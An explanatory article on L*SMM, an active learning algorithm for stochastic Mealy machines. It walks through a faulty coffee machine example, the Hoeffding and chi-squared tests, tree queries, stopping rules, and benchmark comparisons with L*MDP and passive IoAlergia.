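# Active learning of stochastic reactive systems: the work of Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Pill

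## What does the paper try to learn, and from what?

Active automata learning builds a model of a machine or program by experiment. Without reading the code, an algorithm feeds the system inputs, records the outputs, and works out a state diagram that would behave the same way. Most methods assume the system is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs after a restart always give the same outputs. In December 2021, four researchers in Graz, Austria, published an algorithm for systems whose outputs depend partly on chance.

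Engineers want such a model for verification. A model checker is a program that explores a model of a system and computes whether an event such as a crash, a deadlock or an undelivered message can happen, or how probable it is. Often, though, nobody has a model to check. The component may come from a supplier who keeps its internals secret, the documentation may have gaps, or the team may never have had time to write a model and keep it up to date. Even then, engineers usually know which inputs the system accepts and which outputs it can give, and active learning starts from that knowledge.

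Martin Tappler, Edi Muškardin, Bernhard Aichernig and Ingo Pill (2021) presented the algorithm in *Active Model Learning of Stochastic Reactive Systems*, at a conference on software engineering and formal methods. The work came from a laboratory that Aichernig led and that Graz University of Technology ran jointly with the research organisation Silicon Austria Labs. Aichernig (2025) records in his *CV* that he was at the Graz university until April 2025 and is now a professor in Linz.

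The same four people later published a longer open-access article, *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024). It describes the algorithm, called L*SMM in both versions, in more detail and adds a second statistical test, a discussion of how to handle counterexamples, a Bluetooth benchmark and experiments on randomly generated models.

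### One coffee machine, two models

A reactive system takes an input, returns one output, and waits for the next input. The running example of Muškardin and colleagues is a faulty coffee machine with two inputs, inserting a coin and pressing the button. Inserting a coin always produces a beep. Pressing the button then gives coffee with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the machine instead outputs "init" and returns to its starting state, and the customer loses the coin. Pressing the button without paying always gives "init". Inserting a second coin before pressing the button buys nothing extra.

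To learn a model of this machine, the algorithm must be able to reset it and give it one input at a time. Each run is recorded as a trace, a sequence of alternating inputs and outputs that starts from a reset, such as *coin, beep, button, coffee*. The machine, treated as a black box, is called the system under learning.

The 2021 algorithm represents such a system as a stochastic Mealy machine (SMM). An SMM is a tuple ⟨Q, I, O, q₀, δ⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, I is the set of inputs, O is the set of outputs, q₀ is the initial state, and δ assigns to each state and input a probability distribution over pairs of a next state and an output. The coffee machine needs two states, *idle* and *paid*. In *idle*, the button leads back to *idle* with output "init", and a coin leads to *paid* with output "beep". In *paid*, a coin leads back to *paid* with output "beep", and the button leads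 to *idle* with output "coffee" 90% of the time and "init" 10%.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), by contrast, a function Δ assigns to each state and input a distribution over next states only, and a separate function L gives each state a fixed output label, which the system emits when it enters that state. MDPs in other fields often include rewards, but these do not. Inputs have no probabilities in either model, since the user or the environment chooses them.

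Converting the SMM into an MDP creates one MDP state for each pair of an SMM state and an output on a transition leading into it, plus a new initial state with a special label. Transitions into *idle* carry either "init" or "coffee", and transitions into *paid* carry only "beep", so there are three pairs and, with the initial state, four MDP states.

| MDP state | Label | After the button | After a coin |
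|---|---|---|---|
| Start | special start label | (idle, init), probability 1 | (paid, beep), probability 1 |
| (idle, init) | init | (idle, init), probability 1 | (paid, beep), probability 1 |
| (idle, coffee) | coffee | (idle, init), probability 1 | (paid, beep), probability 1 |
| (paid, beep) | beep | (idle, coffee), 0.9; (idle, init), 0.1 | (paid, beep), probability 1 |

The first three rows have identical transitions. A machine behaves the same after serving a coffee as after failing to serve one, so the SMM uses one state for both cases. The MDP needs two because each of its states can have only one label. The start state is a third copy. Labelling it "init" would let it merge with (idle, init), leaving the MDP with three states. In general, an SMM with n states and m outputs can turn into an MDP with as many as n × m + 1 states.

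A learner has to run more experiments because of the duplicate states. In one of the test systems, an agent moves around a grid and gets the output "Wall" when it bumps into a wall. The learned SMM represents a bump as a transition from a state to itself, while the learned MDP has a second state for the same square, labelled "Wall", so the algorithm must estimate every move out of that square twice. The learned SMM has 19 states, compared with 35 for the MDP.

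MDPs remain useful because Prism and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, accept them as input. The method therefore learns the smaller SMM and converts it to an MDP at the end. With the coffee machine's MDP, a model checker could compute, for example, the highest probability of getting a coffee within four inputs. The best strategy is to insert a coin and press the button, then do both again if no coffee comes, which succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A shield, a component that blocks an agent's actions when they are too risky according to a model, uses similar calculations.

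### What the model cannot have: hidden states

In both kinds of model, an input may have several possible outputs, but the current state, input and output together must determine the next state. In symbols, if δ(q, i) gives positive probability to both (q′, o) and (q″, o), then q′ = q″. For an MDP, if one input can lead from a state to two different states, those two must have different labels. The literature calls such models deterministic, even though they are probabilistic, because anyone who has the model and the trace knows exactly which state the system is in.

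The coffee machine passes. From *paid*, the button has two possible outputs, and each of them leads to one known state.

A simple machine can violate this restriction. Suppose each coin has a 10% chance of silently jamming the brewing unit. A jammed machine still beeps at every coin, but its button gives "init" until someone resets it. A working machine that has received a coin always serves coffee. Now *coin, beep* can lead to either a working or a jammed state, and the two look the same in the trace. After one coin, the button gives coffee with probability 0.9, as before. After two coins the probability is 0.81, after three it is 0.729, and it keeps falling with each further coin. A model that obeys the restriction would need a separate state for each number of coins, so no finite model is exact.

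Muškardin and colleagues leave systems of this kind to future work. They expect their algorithm to find an accurate deterministic approximation, but only with many samples, and they report no experiment on this. This is a real limit because many faults in real equipment stay hidden until something else happens.

### Logs or experiments

A passive learner works from a fixed set of traces collected beforehand, typically system logs. IoAlergia, the standard passive algorithm for MDPs, works this way. An active learner chooses the inputs itself, observes the outputs, and uses them to decide what to try next. The difference matters most for behaviour that is rare in ordinary use. If no customer ever puts two coins in the coffee machine, its logs hold no information about what a second coin does, but an active learner can try it. Active learning requires a running system, a way to reset it, and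 time for a great many trials. When a system is already in service and experimenting on it seems too risky, logs may be the only source of traces.

### Angluin's L* for deterministic systems

The 2021 algorithm derives from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a regular set, meaning a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise, by asking a "teacher" two types of question. Angluin (1988) defines both in *Queries and Concept Learning*. In a membership query, the learner names a string, and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the unknown set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a set, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the unknown set or returns a counterexample, a string that belongs to only one of the two sets.

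As Vaandrager (2017) explains in *Model Learning*, a membership query for a machine with outputs is an experiment in which the learner resets the system, gives it a sequence of inputs and observes the outputs. The learner records the results in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence that brings the system to some state, each column stands for a further sequence that probes that state, and each cell holds the last output. The learner treats two rows with the same contents as the same state until an experiment shows a difference between them.

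Take a repaired coffee machine that always serves coffee after a coin. L* begins with one candidate state, the one right after a reset, and also tries every single input from there. The row for *coin* matches nothing so far, because the button now gives coffee. So *coin* becomes a second candidate state, and L* tries every input from there too:

| Inputs so far | Then button | Then coin |
|---|---|---|
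| None (candidate state) | init | beep |
| Coin (candidate state) | coffee | beep |
| Button | init | beep |
| Coin, button | init | beep |
| Coin, coin | coffee | beep |

Every remaining row now equals the row of a candidate state. The table is therefore called closed, and every transition leads to one of the candidate states. Since *coin, button* has the same row as the reset state, pressing the button after paying must lead back to *idle*. Ten experiments, one for each cell, have produced the correct two-state machine. L* submits this machine, called the hypothesis, to an equivalence query.

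Raising the price to two coins shows why L* needs the equivalence query. Pressing the button after one coin now gives "init", so all three rows of the first table are equal and the hypothesis is a one-state machine that never serves coffee. The equivalence query returns the counterexample *coin, coin, button*, and L* adds it and its beginnings as rows. The table is now inconsistent, because the rows for *no input* and *coin* are equal but one more coin makes them differ. L* restores consistency by adding the column *coin, button*, which separates the two rows, and the table then yields three states.

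Each counterexample reveals at least one new state. In the version of the procedure described in the University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the number of equivalence queries therefore never exceeds the number of states in the smallest correct automaton.

The teacher is the weak point, because a black box can respond to inputs but can't confirm that a diagram of it is right. In practice, a testing tool runs many input sequences, and if it finds no difference between the system and the diagram, the learner accepts the diagram as correct. Testing can't confirm this without a bound on how many states the system has, and even with a bound it can take many tests. According to Vaandrager, if the diagram is missing k states, the tool may in the worst case have to try every possible sequence of k inputs. With ten possible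 inputs and three missing states, that is a thousand sequences.

Still, the method finds real bugs. Vaandrager describes a team that used a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. The team learned a four-state model that revealed a security flaw. Another team used model learning on nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and found new flaws in three.

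### Why one answer is not enough

L* runs each experiment once because it is designed for deterministic systems, where a second run would give the same result. This fails when the 10% fault is restored. The rows for *coin* and *coin, coin* belong to the same state, and each has a cell for the result of pressing the button next. In 81% of cases both cells hold "coffee", and the learned machine has no fault. In 18% of cases one holds "coffee" and the other "init", and L* splits one state into two. In the remaining 1% both hold "init", and the learned machine takes money but never serves anything. All three results are wrong, and repeating an experiment may contradict the table.

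The cell therefore has to hold a distribution. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) used such cells to learn MDPs in _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)_, first with an imaginary teacher who returns exact probabilities and then with estimates from repeated sampling. The estimates converge slowly, since after n presses of the button the typical error in the estimated chance of coffee is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), or about 0.03 for a hundred presses and 0.003 for ten thousand.

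Comparing rows also gets harder. In a learning run that Muškardin and colleagues report, the button gave 147 coffees and 16 "init" after one coin, and 65 coffees and 7 "init" after two. The shares of coffee, 90.2% and 90.3%, differ even though they come from the same state, so a learner that required exact equality would keep adding states for as long as it ran.

The learner also cannot control which outputs it gets to follow up. It can choose to insert a coin and press the button, but to find out what the machine does after a failed coffee, it has to wait for one to fail. In the same run, the table held 117 observations of what followed a served coffee and only 15 of what followed a failure. Each further chance event along a trace leaves fewer observations, so the learner has the least data about the states at the end of long, unlikely traces.

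## How does the algorithm build a model when outputs are random?

L*SMM works in rounds, as L* does, but each cell of its table records how many times each output was seen there. Each round starts with a tree query, which is a batch of new experiments on the system. The algorithm adds the results to the table, groups the rows that seem to belong to the same state, repairs gaps in the table and builds a hypothesis. It then searches for a counterexample and decides whether to run another round.

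The 2024 extended version by Muškardin and colleagues contains this table from a run on the faulty coffee machine:

| Type | Trace so far | Then button | Then coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None (just reset) | init 247 | beep 414 |
| Short | coin, beep | coffee 147, init 16 | beep 134 |
| Long | button, init | init 69 | beep 82 |
| Long | coin, beep, button, coffee | init 64 | beep 53 |
| Long | coin, beep, button, init | init 9 | beep 6 |
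| Long | coin, beep, coin, beep | coffee 65, init 7 | beep 61 |

The row labels include outputs, because inputs alone no longer determine the state. The short traces are candidate states. Each long trace adds one input and one observed output to a short trace, and its row shows where that transition leads. A single run can add to several cells. For example, the trace *coin, beep, button, init, coin, beep* adds one to the coin cell of the first row, the "init" count of the second and the coin cell of the fifth.

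### Comparing two rows

Two cells are compatible if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their outputs. An empty cell is compatible with any cell. Two rows are compatible if all their corresponding cells are.

L*SMM takes its main test from IoAlergia. The test rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true probability. After n observations, the share lies within √(ln(2/α) / 2n) of the truth with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a significance level that the user chooses. If two cells come from the same distribution, their shares should therefore differ by no more than the sum of their two margins. For cells with counts f₁ and f₂ and totals n₁ and n₂, the algorithm declares a difference if, for some output o,

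|f₁(o)/n₁ − f₂(o)/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The extended version adds Pearson's chi-squared test, which looks at all the outputs of two cells together. It pools the cells to estimate a common probability for each output, p̂(o) = (f₁(o) + f₂(o)) / (n₁ + n₂), and then measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

χ² = Σᵢ Σₒ (fᵢ(o) − nᵢp̂(o))² / (nᵢp̂(o)).

(The formula printed in the article lacks the square.) The cells count as different if χ² reaches the critical value for k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of distinct outputs in the two cells.

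The Hoeffding and chi-squared tests can give different results on the same data. Muškardin and colleagues swap the two "init" counts from the coffee table, so that one cell holds 147 coffees and 7 failures and the other holds 65 coffees and 16 failures. The shares of coffee are 95.5% and 80.2%, a difference of 0.152. At α = 0.05, the Hoeffding margins are 0.109 and 0.151. Their sum, 0.260, is larger than the difference, so the cells are compatible under the Hoeffding test. The chi-squared statistic is about 13.9, above the critical value of 3.84, so the cells are different under that test.

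The Hoeffding test is more cautious because its margins have to hold for every possible probability, including 50%, where chance variation is largest, and because it adds the two margins in full. For these counts, the chi-squared test amounts to a limit of about 0.08 on the difference in shares. The article's explanation is that the Hoeffding test checks each output separately, but that can't be the reason here, because with only two outputs the share of coffee determines the share of "init".

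This caution means the algorithm needs more samples. With α = 0.05 and equal numbers of observations in both cells, the Hoeffding test needs 185 observations in each cell to separate shares that differ by 0.2, and about 2,950 in each if they differ by 0.05. With fewer observations, the algorithm may treat two states as one.

The chi-squared test is unreliable when an output has occurred only a few times. If the two cells contain two different outputs in total and one of the counts is five or less, the implementation applies Yates's correction, which lowers the statistic and makes a difference harder to detect. Systems that are almost deterministic often trigger this correction, so learning them with the chi-squared test can take more samples. If the cells have no output in common, the implementation uses the Hoeffding test instead.

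### Grouping rows into states

Two rows can both be compatible with a third but not with each other, which can't happen with equal rows in L*. Suppose three rows each have 100 button presses, with 90, 70 and 50 coffees. For these totals the Hoeffding test allows a difference of 0.27, so the 70% row is compatible with both of the others and could be grouped with either, but the 90% and 50% rows are not compatible with each other.

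L*SMM deals with this greedily, using a procedure from the original L*MDP. It picks the short trace with the most observations as a representative and puts every compatible short trace in its group. It repeats this with the remaining traces until none are left, and each group becomes one state.

The result can depend on which row comes first. If the 90% row has slightly more observations than the others, the 70% row is merged into it and the 50% row becomes a second state. If the 70% row has the most, both of the others are merged into it and the model has one state. More data removes the problem, because at 185 presses per row, with the same shares, all three rows count as different.

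The coffee machine's table is an easy case. The reset row, with 661 observations, becomes the first representative. The *coin, beep* row becomes the second because it clearly differs from the first. The button gives "init" 10% of the time after *coin, beep* and 100% of the time after a reset. Every long row is compatible with exactly one of the two representatives, even the row for a failed coffee, which has only nine button presses.

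The original L*MDP would produce more groups from the same data. Tappler and colleagues define two traces as compatible only if they also end in the same output, because an MDP state has a fixed label. L*SMM drops this condition.

### From the table to a hypothesis

As in L*, the table must be closed and consistent, but rows have to be compatible instead of equal. If a long row matches no representative, the algorithm reclassifies its trace as short, which is how *coin, beep* became a candidate state.

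If two compatible short traces lead to incompatible rows after the same input and output, the algorithm adds a column that separates them. On the machine that charges two coins, the column *coin, beep, button* separates the reset state from the state after *coin, beep*.

L* has to run new experiments whenever it adds a row or column. L*SMM can continue with cells that are still empty, because compatibility is defined for any number of observations, and the next tree query will start to fill those cells.

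Once the table is closed and consistent, the algorithm makes one state for each representative and estimates the probabilities from the representative's row. In *paid*, the estimated probability that the button gives coffee is 147/163, or 90.2%. The 72 button presses recorded after a second coin help show that the second coin leads back to *paid*, but the algorithm doesn't use them in this estimate.

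If a state has no observations for some input, that input leads to a special "undefined" state in the hypothesis, which indicates that more sampling is needed. The algorithm also removes rows and columns that don't affect the hypothesis. Some were added only because early, sparse data suggested a difference that later disappeared.

### Searching for counterexamples

L*SMM first looks for errors in the hypothesis using the traces it already has. It follows a recorded trace through the hypothesis to the state where it should end. It then uses the Hoeffding test to compare the outputs recorded after that trace with those recorded after the state's representative. It runs new random tests only if this comparison finds no errors, with at most 150 tests per round in the main experiments of the extended version.

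A counterexample means that the hypothesis is probably missing a state. The implementation has three ways of using it, all borrowed from deterministic learning. Suppose the hypothesis for the two-coin machine has only one state, and the counterexample is *coin, beep, coin, beep, button*:

| Strategy | What the algorithm adds | In the two-coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin-style | Every beginning of the counterexample, as a row | Rows *coin, beep* and *coin, beep, coin, beep* |
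| Longest prefix | Whatever follows the longest beginning that is already a short trace, as a column | Column *coin, beep, coin, beep, button* |
| Rivest and Schapire | The shortest ending that reveals the error, as a column | Column *coin, beep, button* |

For deterministic systems, Rivest and Schapire's method needs only a few runs to find which ending of a counterexample exposes the error in the model. In each run, the learner cuts the counterexample in two, replaces the first part with the representative of the state that part reaches in the current model, and executes the result. It uses binary search to choose where to cut.

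When outputs are random, the learner has to attempt each of those runs many times. Muškardin and colleagues consider a counterexample of length 16 that becomes a trace of length 8 after the replacement. If each step has two equally likely outputs, the system produces that trace once in 2⁸ = 256 attempts on average. Observing it a hundred times would take about 25,600 attempts. The learner also needs a second trace for comparison, and has to repeat the process at each cut the search tries.

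Angluin-style and longest-prefix processing instead enlarge the table and leave the sampling to later rounds. Because long traces are hard to reproduce, the algorithm also sorts its tests by length and starts with short counterexamples. If there is too little data to reveal the missing state straight away, the algorithm reuses the same counterexample in the following rounds until the hypothesis agrees with it.

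### How a tree query chooses its experiments

Sampling is most useful where a row could belong to more than one state, so L*SMM gives each cell an uncertainty of max(2(c − 1), 1), where c is the number of representatives compatible with the cell's row. The uncertainty is 1 for one match, 2 for two and 4 for three. It never falls below 1 because a single match can still be wrong, and even if it is right, more data will improve the estimated probabilities. The number of traces in the query is half the sum of the uncertainties, rounded down.

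All 12 cells in the table for the coffee example are in rows that match one representative, so the next tree query takes six traces. If the row for a failed coffee had two button presses instead of nine, the Hoeffding test at α = 0.05 could not distinguish it from either representative. Each of its two cells would then count twice, and the query would take seven traces.

The uncertainties also influence which inputs the algorithm tries. It merges the sequences for all the cells into a tree and weights each input by the total uncertainty of the cells along that branch. In the coffee table, nine of the 12 sequences start with a coin and three with the button, so a trace starts with a coin 75% of the time. After the beep, the button has a weight of 5 and a second coin a weight of 3. If the algorithm presses the button, chance determines whether coffee comes, and the algorithm follows the branch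 for the output it observes. The trace ends when it leaves the tree.

This wastes fewer runs than insisting on one particular trace. If a run is meant to produce a failed coffee but produces a served one, it still adds to the counts for served coffee.

The original L*MDP used a more complicated set of three queries. A frequency query returned the output counts for a sequence, a complete query checked whether the sequence had been observed often enough for those counts to be used, and a refine query collected new traces, concentrating on sequences with too few observations. Users had to set how many observations were enough and how many new traces each refine query collected. Tappler and colleagues used 300 new traces per refine query for a 35-state grid and 1,000 for a 72-state grid.

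According to Muškardin and colleagues, the tree query replaced the frequency and complete queries. It also takes over data collection from the refine query and sets the number of traces automatically.

### When to stop

L* stops when it finds no counterexample. With random outputs, stopping then would often be too early, because a small amount of data is compatible with many wrong models. L*SMM instead decides when to stop by monitoring the proportion of rows that have exactly one compatible representative.

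The original L*MDP stopped when this proportion reached a fixed threshold, which Tappler and colleagues set at 0.99 in their experiments. Muškardin and colleagues found that this could waste samples. On the 72-state grid and on a model of MQTT, a messaging protocol, the learned model's errors were close to zero by the time the proportion reached about 0.8, and further rounds brought no improvement. L*SMM therefore stops when the proportion has hardly changed for several rounds, unless the "undefined" state is still reachable. Users can also set a minimum and maximum number of rounds, or use a fixed threshold instead.

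This rule only accounts for uncertainty about rows already in the table. If the coffee machine had another fault that occurred once in every thousand paid button presses, there would be a 79% chance that none of the 235 such presses in the table showed it. Every row could then have exactly one match even though the model lacked a state.

### What the theory guarantees

Tappler and colleagues proved that, with unlimited sampling, the hypothesis of the original L*MDP has the correct states and transitions from some point on, and its probabilities approach the true ones. Muškardin and colleagues write that the proof can be adapted to L*SMM, which would then converge to the smallest SMM equivalent to the system. Convergence requires that the stopping rule is off and that random testing gives every trace a nonzero chance of occurring.

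The proof sets α to 1/nʳ after n samples, for some r greater than 2. At most 2 · |O| · n different comparisons are possible, where |O| is the number of outputs, and each is wrong with probability at most 2α. The probability of any error is therefore at most 4 · |O| · n · α. The sum of these bounds over all n is finite, so errors occur only finitely often, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. The margins of the Hoeffding test still shrink to zero, because ln(2/α) grows much more slowly than n.

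Once the comparisons are right, a hypothesis with the wrong structure must have too few states. If the system has m states, there is then a counterexample of at most m² + 1 inputs, and random testing will eventually find it.

Real runs don't meet these conditions. Tappler and colleagues kept α fixed at 0.05 in their experiments because the algorithm generally performed better that way, and the implementation trims the table, which the proof does not allow. More importantly, real runs stop after a finite time. Muškardin and colleagues bound the time taken by individual operations. For example, making the table closed and consistent takes time of order k³ · |O| for k different traces. They give no bound for a whole run because the stopping rule is a heuristic.

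The finished model also has no error bound. It gives the chance of coffee as 90.2% without indicating that this figure comes from 163 button presses. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that estimates taken directly from observation counts ignore statistical error. It cites a research agenda that grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre. The agenda lists a remedy, a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for models with probabilities, as an open challenge. With such a guarantee, the error after a finite number of samples would stay below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence.

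## How many samples does it save, and does it beat passive learning?

On six test systems, the original L*MDP used between 2.5 and 8.9 times as many traces as L*SMM, with similar accuracy. Most of the saving comes from better sampling and earlier stopping, and a smaller part from the switch to Mealy machines. L*SMM was more accurate than IoAlergia on every system, although IoAlergia had to learn from random data.

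### Six systems with known answers

Muškardin and colleagues ran these experiments on simulations so they could compare each learned model with the true one. Two of the systems are gridworlds with 35 and 72 states, in which an agent tries to reach a goal and some moves have random results. The third is a slot machine. The other three are models of the protocols MQTT (61 states), TCP (151) and Bluetooth Low Energy (156). The state counts are for MDPs.

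Earlier projects had learned deterministic models of the three protocols. Muškardin and colleagues added random faults to these models by splitting randomly chosen transitions in two. On these transitions, the system gives its normal output with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it outputs "crash" and moves to a crash state. The models' structure therefore comes from real software, but the randomness is artificial.

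The experiments measure efficiency by the number of traces needed, because on a real system the trials usually take far longer than the computation. If a Bluetooth device needed one second per trace, L*SMM would take about ten hours to learn it and the original L*MDP almost four days.

To measure accuracy, Muškardin and colleagues used the model checker Prism to compute the highest probability of reaching a goal or a crash within a certain number of steps, on both the learned and the true model. The model-checking error is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. In the 72-state gridworld, the best strategy reaches the goal within 14 steps with probability 0.935, and the learned SMM gave 0.940. A harder property to estimate was the probability of reaching the goal within 20 steps without ever entering a square labelled "S", which is 0.142 in the true model. The learned SMM gave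 0.148, but the learned MDP gave 0.214, which is about 50% too high. They repeated every experiment 20 times and reported averages.

### Where the saving comes from

L*SMM differs from the original L*MDP in two ways. It samples and stops differently, and it learns SMMs instead of MDPs. The 2021 improvements also work for MDPs, so the improved MDP learner makes it possible to separate the two effects:

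| System | Original L*MDP (traces) | Improved MDP learner (traces) | L*SMM (traces) | Factor from improvements | Factor from SMMs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-state gridworld | 391,530 | 68,736 | 44,954 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| 72-state gridworld | 515,950 | 199,789 | 113,690 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| MQTT | 300,500 | 68,964 | 39,904 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| TCP | 279,423 | 98,333 | 54,514 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
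| Bluetooth | 317,446 | 94,525 | 35,605 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Slot machine | 1,567,487 | 456,243 | 622,285 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The trace counts come from the 2024 extended version, and the savings factors are calculated from them. Both versions of the article report a saving of "up to 8.7" times, which matches the factor for the small gridworld. The factor for Bluetooth, which only the 2024 version tests, is slightly higher.

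The improvements account for the larger factor on every system. Part of that factor comes from stopping sooner. On the small gridworld, the original L*MDP was slightly more accurate than L*SMM, with a mean error of 0.011 against 0.017, but used almost nine times as many traces.

A fairer test of efficiency is how many traces an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. Muškardin and colleagues switched off the stopping rule and ran L*SMM and the improved MDP learner until every error was at most 0.02. L*SMM needed fewer traces on every system except the slot machine, where the MDP learner needed 25% fewer. They did not test the original L*MDP this way, so it is unclear how much of the first factor would remain at equal accuracy.

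The percentages in the article make the benefit of SMMs look larger than it is. For Bluetooth, L*SMM used 62% fewer traces than the improved MDP learner, but the article reports a 165% improvement because it divides the difference by L*SMM's own trace count. On the small gridworld, L*SMM used 35% fewer traces. The article also says that SMMs shrink the 72-state gridworld by about 75%, but by its own figures the SMM has 42 states, a reduction of 42%.

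For that gridworld, the article gives L*SMM's mean error as 0.04 in one place, but the four errors it lists elsewhere average less than 0.006. The listed errors may compare the true probability with the average estimate over all 20 runs, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. An engineer who learns a model once should expect an error closer to 0.04.

### When Mealy machines cost more

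On the slot machine, L*SMM needed 36% more traces than the improved MDP learner and took about 306 seconds of computing time, compared with 61. Muškardin and colleagues give two reasons. The smallest MDP for this system is only slightly larger than the smallest SMM, so using an SMM avoids little duplication. Many of the MDP's states also have different labels, so the MDP learner can tell them apart without the statistical test that L*SMM needs. If every state had its own label, the learner could get the structure directly from the outputs and would only have to estimate the probabilities.

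Experiments on randomly generated systems confirm that the structure matters. Muškardin and colleagues generated SMMs and MDPs with 5 to 50 states, 3 to 7 inputs and 7 to 15 outputs, and learned each one both as an SMM and as an MDP. When the system was a random SMM, learning an SMM took 53% to 96% fewer traces than learning an MDP. For one system with 10 states, 7 inputs and 15 outputs, the SMM took 19,000 traces and the MDP took 398,000. An MDP for such a system can need up to 10 × 15 + 1 = 151 states.

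When the system was a random MDP, the result usually reversed. SMM learning needed more traces in 15 of the 18 settings, by as much as 73%. The three exceptions all had 4 inputs and 10 outputs.

These generators produce extreme cases. In a random SMM, the output gives little information about the next state, while in a random MDP each state always has the same label. Real systems lie between these extremes, and a user with a black box can't be sure in advance where. Muškardin and colleagues recommend SMMs for most real systems because they are more compact. The five benchmarks other than the slot machine support this, but three of those are protocols with the same kind of artificial crash. Since a crash can happen after many different inputs and outputs, a comparison on a system with natural randomness would be useful.

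### Other settings

The choice of statistical test made less difference. Muškardin and colleagues compared the Hoeffding and chi-squared tests on MQTT and Bluetooth at significance level α = 0.001. Both gave accurate models, with average errors of at most 0.015 on MQTT and 0.09 on Bluetooth. Results varied more with the chi-squared test, and the Hoeffding test tended to give lower errors with fewer traces. Runs that used more traces did not always produce better models.

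The way the algorithm handles counterexamples had a larger effect. On Bluetooth, Rivest and Schapire's method needed 24,188 traces and Angluin's needed 41,237. On the slot machine, Angluin's needed fewer, 564,368 compared with 1,083,828. The longest-prefix method needed the fewest traces on MQTT and TCP, but about twice as many as Angluin's on both gridworlds. Muškardin and colleagues recommend Angluin's method because it never did very badly. Rivest and Schapire's may suit systems that are mostly deterministic.

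This experiment also shows roughly how much the trace counts vary. The TCP figure for Angluin's method is identical to the main result, which suggests that the main experiments used this method too. On the other five systems, the two sets of averages differ by 9% to 23%. With the second set, the total saving would be 9.9-fold on the small gridworld and 7.7-fold on Bluetooth, so "eight to ten times in the best cases" is a safer summary than 8.7.

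### How IoAlergia learns from fixed traces

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduced IoAlergia, the passive algorithm in the comparison. It starts by combining all the traces into a prefix tree. The root is the state after a reset, each branch adds one input and one output, and each node records how many traces passed through it. Traces share a path until they first differ. At this point every distinct history has its own node, so the tree describes the data exactly but can't be used to predict anything beyond it.

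IoAlergia then merges nodes that seem to be the same state. Starting from the root, it builds up a set of confirmed states. It takes a node directly after a confirmed state and compares it with each confirmed state. Two nodes match only if they have the same output label and the Hoeffding test finds no difference between their outputs for any input. The same must hold for the nodes that follow them after the same inputs and outputs, all the way down the tree.

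If the node matches a confirmed state, IoAlergia redirects the node's incoming transition to that state and adds up the counts of the two branches. If the node matches none, it becomes a confirmed state itself. When no unconfirmed nodes are left, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities and finishes.

With traces from the faulty coffee machine, the node for *coin, beep* would become a confirmed state. The node for *coin, beep, coin, beep* has the same label and leads to coffee about as often, so IoAlergia would merge it into the first, and the branch for a second coin would become a loop.

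The test is the same one L*SMM uses, but IoAlergia can't collect more data when a comparison is uncertain, so with too little data it merges too much. The user can adjust this through the significance level, which Mao and colleagues call ε. A smaller ε allows larger differences and gives a smaller model. They choose the value that maximises the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for its size:

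BIC = log P(data) − ½ · |Q| · |I| · |O| · log N,

where P(data) is the probability that the model assigns to the data, |Q|, |I| and |O| are the numbers of states, inputs and outputs, and N is the number of symbols in the data. With unlimited data in which every input keeps occurring, IoAlergia recovers the correct structure, and its probabilities approach the true ones.

Mao and colleagues tested IoAlergia on a slot machine with three reels, where the player chooses which reel to spin. The version with four spins has 437 states. IoAlergia learned a model with 436 states from 5,832 sequences of random inputs, and one with all 437 from 23,246 sequences. The task is easier than you might expect from the number of states, because each state's label gives the symbols on the reels and the number of spins so far.

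In a second version of the machine, two kinds of "bar" symbol look identical but change the odds on the other reels. A deterministic model can't represent this hidden state. The learned models still approximated the highest and lowest chances of winning each prize well. But with bars on the first two reels and the third still to spin, the true chance of three bars was 0.30, and the learned four-spin model gave 0.07. A model can therefore do well on the properties checked and still be badly wrong about others. The mean errors of L*SMM average over a handful of properties for each system, so they too could miss large errors on other properties.

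### Active against passive

Tappler and colleagues had already found in 2019 that the original L*MDP was more accurate than IoAlergia on about the same amount of data. Muškardin and colleagues followed the same method and gave IoAlergia as many random traces as the original L*MDP had used. It therefore had 2.5 to 8.9 times as much data as L*SMM:

| System | Mean error, L*SMM | Mean error, original L*MDP | Mean error, IoAlergia |
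|---|---|---|---|
| 35-state gridworld | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.667 |
| 72-state gridworld | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.163 |
| MQTT | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| TCP | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Bluetooth | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Slot machine | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

An error of 0.667 makes a model useless, since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. On MQTT, by contrast, the three algorithms perform almost equally well, and passive learning would have been good enough.

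Random inputs explore some of these systems poorly. In the 72-state gridworld, the best strategy nearly always reaches the goal within 14 steps, but an agent that moves at random reaches it within 50 steps only a few per cent of the time. Most random traces therefore contain little data about the squares near the goal, which matter most for the probabilities in the test. L*SMM spreads its experiments over all rows of its table, including those for states far from the start.

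But the comparison changes both the data and the algorithm that processes it. The article doesn't test IoAlergia on the traces that L*SMM collected, which would show how much of the difference comes from choosing the inputs. It does mention active extensions of IoAlergia, so an algorithm can both merge states and choose inputs.

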